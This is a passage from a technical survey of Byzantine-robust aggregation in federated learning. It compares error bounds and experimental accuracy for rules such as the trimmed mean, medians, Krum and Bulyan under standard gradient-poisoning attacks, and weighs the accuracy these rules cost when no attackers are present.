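The term √(d/(nm)) is the ordinary sampling error from nm examples, which remains even without attackers. The term (f/n)/√m is the error the attackers add. Adding workers while f/n stays the same reduces only the sampling error, whereas collecting more examples per worker reduces both. For a single parameter, and ignoring constants, the attackers' term is larger once f exceeds √n, so 100 attackers among 10,000 phones add as much error as sampling does.

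The proof assumes that each worker is Byzantine independently with probability f/n, though Yin and colleagues expect the result to hold for a fixed number of attackers too. The squared error here grows as (f/n)², while the noise floor in the previous section grew as f/n. The difference again comes from how far honest messages can fall from the centre. A bell curve has few extreme values, so attackers can't hide far out, but a limit on the variance alone permits rare, very distant honest messages, where attackers can hide.

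Several methods match or nearly match this lower bound. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. Its last column assumes 10,000 workers with 100 examples each, where 100 of the workers are Byzantine.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm (lower bound) | (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) | 0.002 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = f | (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) | 0.002 |
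| Coordinate-wise median | (f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m | 0.012 |
| Geometric median of group averages | √(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm) | 0.011 |

The median's extra 1/m term comes from skewness. If a few large gradients balance many small ones, the median differs from the mean, even with infinitely many workers. Averaging over m examples makes each worker's gradient less skewed, so the term becomes harmless once each worker has about as many examples as there are workers, though phones usually have far fewer. The trimmed mean avoids this term but needs an upper limit on f and gradients whose extreme values are exponentially rare, while the median needs only bounded variance and skewness.

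These guarantees do not carry over easily to large models. The median theorem requires several times as many workers as parameters. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such requirement, but its error bound is multiplied by the number of parameters.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) presents a method that comes close to the lower bound without requiring the value of f. The server uses the Huber estimator, which switches from mean to geometric median at a distance set by the noise, the number of parameters and the number of examples. When attackers are few, the error matches the bound of Yin and colleagues, apart from logarithms and a factor of √d. As f/n approaches one half, the attackers' term grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2f/n), which is about 4 for 8 attackers in 17. The corresponding factor in the trimmed mean's bound is 1/(½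 − f/n), which is 34 in the same case.

Zhao and colleagues also let the workers' distributions differ slightly. This adds a term of order (f/n)s to the error bound, where s measures the spread of the workers' true gradients, again ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters. This term doesn't shrink as workers collect more examples, unlike the term attackers add when the distributions are identical.

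## Experiments under attack: how much accuracy is lost

The impossibility results describe the learning problem that most favors the attacker. Experiments instead use real data and specific attacks, and measure accuracy on new examples. One successful attack is enough to prove that a rule can fail, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the rule is safe, because a stronger attack may exist. The lowest accuracy in an experiment is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy the rule can guarantee.

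### Five standard attacks

Most studies use the same few attacks. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust training, includes a suite of them that researchers can run against any aggregation rule.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced A Little Is Enough (ALIE) in 2019. Every attacker sends the honest average, or an estimate of it, shifted by η standard deviations in each parameter, where η is small enough for the result to pass as an ordinary message. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2024) restates the original method for choosing η. With 17 workers a majority is nine, so four attackers need five honest workers whose values lie further from the average than the false one, on the same side. If the 13 honest values follow a bell curve, about five of them lie more than 0.29 standard deviations below the average. The attackers therefore shift their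 messages down by 0.29 standard deviations, and the median lands on the false value. The squared error is only about 0.09 times the variance, but the error has the same direction in every round.

Fall of Empires (FOE) tries to reverse the direction of the server's step. The attackers send (1 − η) times the honest average, which points backwards when η exceeds 1. If the rule's output also points backwards, the attack succeeds outright, because the server's step then raises the honest loss. This can happen only if the aggregation error is larger than the honest gradient. The attack therefore gets easier as training proceeds, since the honest gradient shrinks while the honest workers' gradients still differ from one another.

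Sign flipping is the special case η = 2, in which the attackers send the negative of the honest average. In label flipping, the attackers run the correct program on mislabeled data. On handwritten digits, they replace each label l with 9 − l, so a 2 is labeled 7.

In the mimic attack, from the bucketing paper, all the attackers copy one honest worker's message. If the workers' data are alike, the copied message differs from the average only by noise, which changes from round to round and largely cancels out. Mimic therefore depends almost entirely on heterogeneity, whereas attackers using ALIE can hide behind either heterogeneity or gradient noise.

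### Four rules on handwritten digits

In the paper that introduced κ, Allouah and colleagues tested four rules against all five attacks. They used MNIST to train a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters and has about 176,000 parameters. Four of the 17 workers were Byzantine, and the honest workers' data were split so unevenly that many of them held mostly one or two digits. Each run used local momentum and lasted 800 steps, with 25 images per worker per step. Each figure is the average of five runs with different random seeds. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy.

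They also strengthened two of the attacks, ALIE and FOE. In every step, the attackers tried a range of values of η and kept the one that moved the rule's output furthest from the honest average. To do this, the attackers must know the rule and every honest message.

| Rule | ALIE | FOE | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 10.28% | 12.76% | 51.17% | 86.78% |
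| Coordinate-wise median | 68.74% | 19.48% | 33.34% | 27.96% | 64.01% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.16% | 69.96% | 36.87% | 27.45% | 89.83% |
| Geometric median | 92.01% | 65.61% | 93.94% | 57.86% | 96.85% |

The accuracy loss ranges from about 1 percentage point, for the geometric median under Mimic, to 88 points, for Krum under ALIE, where the model does no better than guessing one of ten digits. Under the worst attack for each, the geometric median loses 40 points, the trimmed mean 71 and the coordinate-wise median 79.

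Even these figures make the rules look better than they are. Each is the highest test accuracy the model reached at any point in the 800 steps, so the final model was at most that accurate. An operator could stop training at the peak only with a trusted test set. Taking the maximum of many noisy measurements also biases the figures upward.

Across seeds, the standard deviation was 9 points for the trimmed mean's worst result and 11 for the coordinate-wise median's, so five runs do not clearly separate 27% from 19%. The geometric median's lead is better supported, because it beat the trimmed mean by 30 points under the same attack, sign flipping, with similar variation. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) also found that methods based on the geometric median withstood sign flipping better than methods based on the mean,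 in a test with ten workers with uneven data, one of them Byzantine.

Sign flipping hurt the trimmed mean and the geometric median more than the optimised FOE did, even though FOE can send the same messages by choosing η = 2. The trimmed mean reached 27.45% accuracy under sign flipping and 69.96% under FOE. Assuming the search covered η = 2, the attackers chose other values that caused a larger aggregation error at that step but much less harm over the whole run. Maximising the error in each round therefore does not always do the most damage overall, and an attacker who planned ahead might do better than any of the five attacks.

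### Why the coefficients mispredict the ranking

The published bounds on κ for 17 workers and four attackers rank the methods differently from the experiment. By these bounds, the trimmed mean should come first at 3.85, followed by the two medians, tied at 8.35, and then Krum, close behind. In the experiment, the two medians' worst results are 38 points apart, and the trimmed mean does far worse than the geometric median.

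Loose proofs are only part of the reason. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient is 0.44 and the geometric median's is at least 1.60, so the trimmed mean does have the smaller worst-case error in a single round. But the worst case requires honest messages that happen to suit the attackers, and the rules rank differently on a more ordinary input.

Suppose the 13 honest messages have independent, normally distributed noise in each of many parameters, and the four attackers all send the same message, which lies below every honest value in every parameter. The coordinate-wise median is then the fifth-lowest honest value, which is on average 0.39 standard deviations below the mean. The trimmed mean is the average of the nine lowest honest values, which is on average 0.48 standard deviations below the mean. After allowing for random variation, the aggregation error is about 0.21 times the honest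 variance for the median and 0.26 times for the trimmed mean.

The geometric median does better. Every message pulls on it with a force of 1, so the 4 attackers pull with a combined force of 4. With many parameters, the honest messages deviate from their average in nearly unrelated directions, and their sideways pulls cancel. If the median moves a distance D towards the attackers and the honest variance is V, the 13 honest workers pull it back with a force of 13 · D/√(D² + V). The two forces balance when D² = 0.10 · V.

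For Krum to select their message, the attackers must keep it close enough to the honest ones. A message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 13 nearest messages, which is 26V for an honest message. A false message at distance D from the honest average, in an unrelated direction, is at squared distance V + D² from each honest one. Its 13 nearest messages are the four identical false ones, at distance zero, and nine honest ones, so its score is 9(V + D²). Krum selects it whenever this score is below 26V, so D² can be anything below 17/9 · V, or about 1.89V.

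| Rule | Worst-case coefficient κ* | Error on bell-curve messages, divided by the variance | Lowest accuracy in the MNIST study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 1.60 to 8.35 | 0.10 | 57.86% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 0.26 | 27.45% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.60 | 0.21 | 19.48% |
| Krum | 1.89 to 8.42 | 1.89 | 10.19% |

The bell-curve errors rank the geometric median first and Krum last, as in the experiment, but reverse the middle two, which were also close in the experiment. Uneven data may explain this. When only a few workers hold a digit, their large values in that digit's parameters barely affect a median, while the trimmed mean averages nine values and is more likely to keep some of them. This is a conjecture that the measured accuracies alone can't confirm.

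The calculation also raises the lower bound on Krum's coefficient from 1.60 to 1.89, which makes Krum's worst case worse than the coordinate-wise median's. The calculation holds exactly if the honest messages are all equally far from one another, and for other numbers of workers it gives a lower bound of n/(n − 2f).

It may also explain why Krum reached 51% under sign flipping but only 10% under FOE. To reverse the step, the attackers need only a small message pointing opposite to the honest average. Its distance from that average is slightly more than the average's length. Krum accepts such a message once the honest workers' root-mean-square distance from their average, divided by the average's length, exceeds 0.73. A sign-flipped message is twice as far away, so Krum accepts it only once this ratio exceeds 1.46. Early in training, when the average gradient is long, Krum can reject sign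 flipping but not FOE, whose message length the attackers can adjust. The geometric median's output reverses only when the ratio exceeds 3.1.

### One bad parameter among thousands

The distance between two messages combines their differences over all parameters, so a small difference in every parameter can give the same distance as a large difference in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. The attackers send the honest average with one parameter changed by the largest amount that the aggregation rule will still accept.

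An attacker can change a single parameter more in a larger model. If the honest values of each of d parameters have a standard deviation of δ, honest messages lie about δ√d from their average. A false message can lie at a similar distance with the whole difference in one parameter. By the calculation above, Krum with 17 workers and four attackers accepts a change of up to 1.37 · δ√d. For the network of about 80,000 parameters that El Mhamdi and colleagues trained on MNIST, that is nearly 390 standard deviations. The geometric median's error in one parameter can reach about 91 standard deviations. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean don't have this weakness, because they compare each parameter only with other workers' values for the same parameter.

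In the first MNIST test, 27 of 57 workers were Byzantine and attacked for only the first 50 rounds. Krum's model was still useless 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 18 Byzantine workers out of 39, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy after 1,000 rounds. The medoid, a version of the geometric median, produced no useful model in either test. Like Krum, it can output a false message unchanged, because it must output one of the submitted messages. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the true geometric median.

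The paper's remedy, Bulyan, combines the two ways of comparing messages. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time setting aside the message the rule selects, until it has n − 2f messages. For each parameter, it then takes the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With 39 workers and nine attackers, the server selects 21 messages and averages three values per parameter. At most nine of the 21 can be false, so honest values always lie on both sides of the ones the server averages.

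El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that each parameter of Bulyan's output is, on average, within order σ/√d of an honest worker's value, where σ² is the total gradient noise. Their earlier attack could shift one parameter by order σ. With nine Byzantine workers out of 39, Bulyan performed about as well on both datasets as averaging the honest gradients. Krum failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1, but at 0.2 it withstood the attack and learned more slowly.

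Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f attackers, so with 17 workers it can tolerate three, one fewer than in the 2023 MNIST study. Its proof also assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. Bulyan limits the error in each parameter, but the total error can still be large. If each of the d parameters is off by σ/√d, the squared length of the error is σ², as much as the whole noise variance. An attacker who can't put a large error into one parameter can still spread small errors over all of them, as the ALIE attack did a year later.

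Later work has tried to reduce the total error. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduced a rule that has strong bounds on the bias in high dimensions and runs in near-linear time, which makes it practical for neural networks. In the paper's experiments, the rule neutralised many existing attacks.

### Attacks designed for a particular rule

The original ALIE attackers need to know neither the honest messages, whose average and spread they estimate from their own workers' data, nor the rule that combines them. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir developed a general attack that uses both. They used the sensitivity curve, which the statistician John Tukey proposed for measuring how much extra data points change an estimate:

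n · [F(honest and false messages) − F(honest messages only)]

The attackers look for the false message that makes this vector as long as possible. They also require the vector's direction to stay close to its direction in the previous round, so that the errors accumulate.

Schroth and colleagues tested the new attack on 30 machines that exchanged models without a server, with MNIST divided among them at random. With no attackers, the rules reached 96% to 98% accuracy. The attack reduced the accuracy of a parameter-by-parameter version of the Huber estimator to that of random guessing. It also did more damage than ALIE or very large values to a rule that repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average. They found no equally damaging attack on a rule that clips distant messages, because the most damaging message in one round did not align with the most damaging message in the next.

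A separate test confirms that the direction of the false messages matters. Schroth and colleagues attacked the median with large false messages while the machines learned a linear regression. Messages in a new random direction each round did the least harm. When the attackers always sent messages pointing against the honest update, a few attackers slowed learning considerably and a larger number stopped it. This supports the convergence theorems' assumption that a serious attacker will choose errors that don't cancel.

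However, the sensitivity curve measures the change from the rule's own output on honest messages, which may already be wrong. In the ten-worker example, attackers trying to move the median as far as possible would send large numbers, which would bring it closer to the honest average. False zeros don't move the median at all, but they leave it three times as far from the honest average as large numbers do. When every machine has similar data, as in the MNIST test, the rule's output on honest messages is nearly the same as the honest average, so it matters little which one attackers try to move the result away from. When the data is uneven, attackers should maximise the distance from the honest average, as Allouah and colleagues had them do.

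Malinovsky and colleagues tested a simpler way of fitting an attack to a rule. In each round, the attackers tried four false messages on the server's rule and chose among them based on its output. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with uneven data, 20 honest workers and five attackers. When the server averaged messages in small groups and then took the geometric median, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. When it took the plain average after the same grouping, and the attackers still tested their messages on the geometric median, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0%. The robust rule thus prevented a complete collapse, but accuracy still fell by 52 points.

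### Recent tests with similar and uneven data

Heterogeneous data often turns a small loss of accuracy into a failed model. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum on image datasets with 30% Byzantine workers. When all workers drew from the same distribution, each rule's accuracy under its worst attack was about 80%. When the data were distributed unevenly across workers, the rules often did no better than the 10% expected from guessing, especially under the ALIE and FOE attacks.

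Malinovsky and colleagues varied how unevenly the data were divided among workers, while eight of the 25 workers were Byzantine and sent a negative multiple of the honest average. They divided the classes at random with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a lower concentration leaves each worker with fewer classes. At a concentration of 0.1, the value used in the 2023 MNIST study, the model reached 69.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 86.9% at 1 and 90.1% at 10. The error floor κG² predicts this pattern, since more similar data lower G², although the test doesn't check the size of the floor.

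*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a smaller loss in models for banking and healthcare. With a quarter of the workers Byzantine, the trimmed mean reached an accuracy of 0.767, compared with 0.84 for training without attackers and 0.65 to 0.68 for plain averaging under attack. It therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy that plain averaging lost. That advantage disappeared when the workers also added random noise to protect privacy, and accuracy fell to about 0.65. This fits the theory too, because such noise increases the variance of the honest messages.

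### Larger models and language models

The networks in the early MNIST tests had at most a few hundred thousand parameters. Malinovsky and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million, and trained it with Muon, the geometric median and grouped messages. With five attackers among 25 workers, their adaptive attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 74.0%. Accuracy on the class the model recognised worst fell further, from 72.4% to 25.1%.

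Stronger attacks did much more damage. ViT-Tiny, a five-million-parameter transformer (the kind of network that underlies language models), reached 66.5% accuracy without attackers, but only 31.7% under an amplified form of sign flipping and 25.3% under a stronger version of the directional attack. Replacing Muon with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, lowered accuracy under the same two attacks to 21.5% and 18.0%.

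The timing of an attack seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model. ResNet-18 reached 30.4% accuracy when the stronger directional attack ran throughout 500 rounds of training. In another test, Malinovsky and colleagues trained the model for 500 rounds without an attack, then for 200 more. It reached 91.4% with no attackers in the second stage and 83.7% under the same kind and strength of attack as before. The second attack lasted fewer rounds, which accounts for some of the difference. But the MNIST test by El Mhamdi and colleagues also suggests that timing matters, since 50 rounds of attack at the start were enough to ruin the model.

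This may be why fine-tuned language models have lost less accuracy. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower task. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. The workers estimated how the loss changes by trying slightly altered parameters instead of computing gradients directly, and their messages were combined with a trimmed mean. The worst attacks reduced accuracy by about 1% on judging whether a film review is positive, and by 7% to 8% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and on sorting questions by topic.

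A loss of 1% to 8% is far below the trimmed mean's 71-point loss on MNIST, but the difference can't be attributed to the model's size, because the language model also started with most of its abilities in place, its workers' data were less uneven, and the training method was different. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter language model from scratch on a collection of simple stories. Under attack, the model predicted the text better when trained with Muon than with the other optimisers they tried, so the choice of optimiser affects the damage there as well. Both language models are far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter one that unvetted participants trained over the internet, and no controlled attack experiment covered here comes close to that scale.

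## The cost when attackers are few, weak or absent

In the tests above, the attackers caused part of the lost accuracy and the aggregation rule caused part. A run with no attackers isolates the rule's part. If every worker is honest, the server should average all the messages, and any other output is an error. A robust rule introduces this error by discarding or discounting messages that look unusual, because the server can't verify that every worker is honest.

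### The price of tolerance

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that this error has a minimum, which grows with f̂, the number of attackers the rule can tolerate. The earlier example of thirteen workers who send 0 and four who send 1 shows why. A rule that tolerates four attackers must output 0, because the four might be Byzantine. It therefore outputs 0 even when all 17 are honest and the true average is 4/17, or 0.24. The squared error is then 4/13 of the variance. In general, with no attackers, the worst-case coefficient is at least

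f̂ / (n − f̂)

For 17 workers, that is 0.31 if the rule tolerates four attackers and 0.89 if it tolerates eight. With four attackers actually present, the minimum for the rule that tolerates four (f̂ = 4) was 0.44, so about 70% of it remains when there are no attackers.

The trimmed mean reaches the minimum exactly. With f̂ = 4, it averages the middle nine of the 17 values. That average lies between the average of the lowest thirteen values and the average of the highest thirteen. By the earlier inequality for subsets, the squared error of each of those two averages is at most 4/13 of the variance, so the same limit applies to the trimmed mean. The medians have no setting for f̂, so they always carry the error that comes with maximum tolerance. With 17 honest workers, the coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 0.89, and the geometric median's is at most 1.

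Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the minimum to any true number of attackers f up to f̂:

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The table gives this minimum for 17 workers.

| Attackers present | Rule set for 1 | Rule set for 4 | Rule set for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | No guarantee | 0.44 | 1.60 |
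| 8 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 8.00 |

Chen and colleagues combined Krum with nearest neighbor mixing and proved a coefficient of at most 84 times the minimum, to show that the formula has the right order of magnitude. The trimmed mean achieves the minimum exactly here too, although Chen and colleagues thought that the common rules did not, because they relied on the coefficients published in 2023. Whatever values the attackers send, the trimmed mean's output lies between the average of the n − f − f̂ lowest honest values and the average of the n − f − f̂ highest. The inequality for subsets then gives a coefficient of f̂/(n − f − f̂), with no extra factor. The numbers in the table are therefore also the trimmed mean's exact coefficients.

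Setting f̂ too low is much more dangerous than setting it too high. If a server trims four values from each end and five attackers send enormous numbers, one of those numbers will be among the nine values averaged, so the attackers can move the result anywhere. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge from any starting point and at any constant learning rate, even on a loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

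Setting f̂ too high leaves an error floor. Yang and colleagues proved this for training with no attackers. In the more general version by Chen and colleagues, for every rule that tolerates f̂ attackers there is a problem on which the squared gradient stays, in the long run, at or above

f̂ · G² / (n − f − f̂)

and the excess loss at or above this amount divided by 2μ. In their construction the Byzantine workers behave exactly like honest ones, so the rule does all the damage. If thirteen of 17 honest workers hold the number 0 and four hold 1, a rule set for four attackers sides with the thirteen in every round. The model settles at 0, as though the other four had never taken part.

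### Measured accuracy without attackers

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. They varied the number of values trimmed from each end and how unevenly they divided the data. "Very uneven" below means a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, and "nearly even" means 10. In half of the runs, four workers were Byzantine and sent random numbers.

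| f̂ | No attackers, very uneven | No attackers, nearly even | Four attackers, very uneven | Four attackers, nearly even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With no attackers present, trimming for four attackers (f̂ = 4) lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on very uneven data but only 2 on nearly even data. This fits a floor proportional to G². On the very uneven data, 13 of the 17 points were already lost at f̂ = 2.

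With f̂ = 4 and very uneven data, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none. The attackers' random numbers probably landed at both ends of the range, so they took up about four of the eight places that trimming removes. The server then discarded about four of twelve honest values per parameter, whereas without attackers it discarded eight of sixteen. The honest data also differed between the two runs, which may account for some of the gap. The attackers therefore didn't necessarily cause the whole shortfall between 66% and the 55% accuracy measured under attack.

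Yang and colleagues found larger losses with the same network and dataset. On very uneven data with no attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from about 89% to about 40% with MultiKrum, and to 10%, no better than guessing, with the trimmed mean. The two studies trained their models differently, so the size of the loss is specific to each set-up, but both found far larger losses on uneven data.

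### Choosing how many attackers to tolerate

An operator who suspects an attack has to weigh the certain loss of accuracy from a robust rule against the possible collapse of the plain average. The accuracies measured by Chen and colleagues give a rough break-even point. Suppose there are either four attackers or none, and the operator chooses between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4 to maximize expected accuracy. On very uneven data, the robust rule lowers accuracy by 17 points if nobody attacks and raises it by 45 if somebody does, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 28%. On nearly even data, it lowers accuracy by 2 points or raises it by 66, so a chance of 3.4% is enough.

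These thresholds depend on the attack. An attack subtler than sending random numbers would do less harm to the plain average and more to the trimmed mean, which would make the robust rule less attractive. But an operator may care more about avoiding a ruined model than about average accuracy. An operator who notices a collapse can restart with a robust rule, but loses the computation already done.

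Once the operator has decided to use a robust rule, overestimating f is safer than underestimating it. With four attackers and nearly even data, accuracy was 26% at f̂ = 3 and 74% at f̂ = 7. On very uneven data, f̂ = 7 lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with the correct setting, while f̂ = 3 lowered it by 43.

The setting can also change during training. Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) gives a recipe based on work by Yang and colleagues at the university. The server uses a robust rule for most of training, so that a faulty machine doesn't force a restart, then switches to the plain average near the end if the cluster is healthy. In the example with thirteen 0s and four 1s, the robust rule brings the model to 0. After the switch, at a learning rate of 0.1, each round closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.24, so 22 rounds remove 90% of the error.

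This suits a data centre, where the main danger is broken hardware and engineers can check the machines. It is riskier with hostile participants, who can behave well until the server drops its defence and then attack.

### When attackers can only change labels

The plain average is vulnerable because a false message can be arbitrarily large, but some attackers can't send such messages. If users of an email system mark spam as legitimate, for example, their machines still correctly compute gradients from the wrongly labelled examples. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* studies this case, in which the poisoned workers' gradients stay within some distance A of the honest average.

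The output of the plain average then differs from the honest average by f/n times the poisoned workers' average deviation, so by at most (f/n)A. A robust rule's error depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and on the rule's constant ρ, which limits its error to ρξ. Both guarantees carry over to training with local momentum. Apart from terms that vanish, and with the same constant factor, the squared gradient settles below

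| Rule | Error floor, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (f/n)² · A² |
| Robust rule | ρ² · ξ² |

The average has the better guarantee if A/ξ is less than ρ divided by f/n. When at most a third of the workers are poisoned, ρ can't be below f/(n − 2f), so the average has the better guarantee against every robust rule if

A/ξ < n / (n − 2f)

The limit is 1.25 for one poisoned worker in ten and 1.9 for four in 17. The condition favours the average when honest workers differ greatly, since ξ is then large. It compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that the average will perform better on a particular dataset.

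False labels can't make A very large in softmax regression, the linear classifier from the RSA tests, because the gradient for each class is the image multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, whatever the label. If each honest worker holds only one class and the images are of similar brightness, ξ is of the same order as A. The paper also proves that no algorithm that ignores the workers' identities can guarantee a floor below the order of (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When the data are this uneven, the plain average is therefore as good as any such algorithm, up to a constant factor.

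The ten-worker example already had this form, because the two quiet attackers sent numbers that an honest worker could hold. If they can send only 0 or 1, they can move the mean at most 0.125 from the honest average, while the median can be off by 0.375.

The protection disappears if attackers can also change the images, since a pixel value of a million gives an enormous gradient. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain robust rules are optimal against poisoned data when the disturbance has no limit. The two results don't conflict, because they differ in how much harm a poisoned worker can do.

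In the label-poisoning paper's experiments, one of ten workers flipped the labels of some or all of its MNIST images. The network was small, with two layers of 50 units. The rule FABA repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average, and LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| Dirichlet concentration | Labels the poisoned worker flips | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
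|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearly even) | None | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 (extremely uneven) | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The full experiment had 36 combinations of unevenness and flipping rate, and also tested centered clipping. The plain average was the most accurate rule in 21 of them and beat the trimmed mean in all 36, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point. It won most often when the data were very uneven or the worker flipped few labels. But at a concentration of 0.1 with every label flipped, LFighter beat it by 11 points. The average was clearly worse than the robust rules when the workers had similar data and trained a linear classifier. So the plain average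 is a sensible choice only if the data are uneven enough and the operator is confident that the attackers can't do anything worse than poison labels.

The rows with no flipped labels also show how much tolerating attackers lowers accuracy. Trimming one value from each end lowered it by 0.1 points on nearly even data and by 14.5 points on the most uneven data.

### How many attackers do deployed systems face?

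Most experiments assume far more attackers than a network of phones is likely to contain. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that published attacks assumed attackers controlled up to 25% of participants, and published defences assumed up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean hacking 250 million phones.

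They tested attacker shares that they considered practical, which were 0.1% of participants if the attacker only corrupts data and 0.01% if the attacker controls the messages themselves. Among a billion phones, those shares would still be 1,000,000 and 100,000 phones. The server used the plain average. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attackers | 0.1% send updates from false data | 0.01% send false messages |
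|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the plain average highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for false data, but losing 9 or 10 points of accuracy to one participant in 10,000 is a serious failure. Their case for simple defences is stronger. Even with 1% of participants compromised, attacks reduced accuracy under the robust rules by less than 1% in most settings, and norm-bounding protected as well as more elaborate rules. Norm-bounding shortens any message longer than a threshold τ and then takes the plain average. If f of n messages are false, they can move that average by at most 2τf/n, which is 0.002τ when f/n is 0.1%.

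Cheap defences also lose little accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants and uneven data.

| Rule | Accuracy without attackers |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |
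| RSA | 35.6% |
| signSGD with majority vote | 35.1% |

Krum lost 40 points because it used only one participant's message, while MultiKrum lost less than half a point. RSA came close to the benchmark in its own tests with linear classifiers, but its result here suggests that those tests are not a reliable guide. The trimmed mean's score depends on how many values are removed. The version tested here removes as many values from each end as there are attackers in the round, so with few or no attackers it is nearly the plain average.

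A server that trains a model across phones usually samples only a few of them each round, which makes a high f̂ even more wasteful. If it picks 50 and 0.1% of all phones are compromised, 95% of rounds have no attacker, and only about one round in 50,000 has more than two. In a round without attackers, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 has a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.92 for the coordinate-wise median. A round with three attackers could still ruin the model unless the server also limits message length.

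According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the plain average was the only rule in use in 2021 among deployed applications, including Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of WeBank, a Chinese bank. This may no longer hold. The attackers' shares are estimates based on how hard it is to take over many phones, not field measurements. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew real systems but also had an interest in the conclusion.

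Banks and hospitals that train a model together form smaller groups, with at most about a hundred members. Each member is therefore a much larger share of the group, but contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In the experiments, false data had no effect on these groups' models, even with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues judged attacks with false messages unlikely in such groups but did not rule them out.

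Their estimates don't apply to training that anyone can join, because an attacker can join without hacking a device. Covenant-72B, which accepted unvetted participants, used stronger protection than plain averaging. It scored updates and also rescaled them. Rescaling limits a participant's influence in much the same way as norm-bounding.

### Honest workers with unusual data

Robust aggregation reduces accuracy mainly for honest workers whose data differ from the rest. In the example where thirteen workers hold 0 and four hold 1, each worker's loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is the number it holds.

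| | Model | Loss of each worker with 0 | Loss of each worker with 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.24 | 0.028 | 0.292 | 0.090 |
| Any rule set for four attackers | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.118 |

The robust rule raises the average loss by 31% and the minority's by 71%, while the majority gets a perfect model. Reporting only average accuracy would hide most of the harm, and most participants would have no reason to complain.

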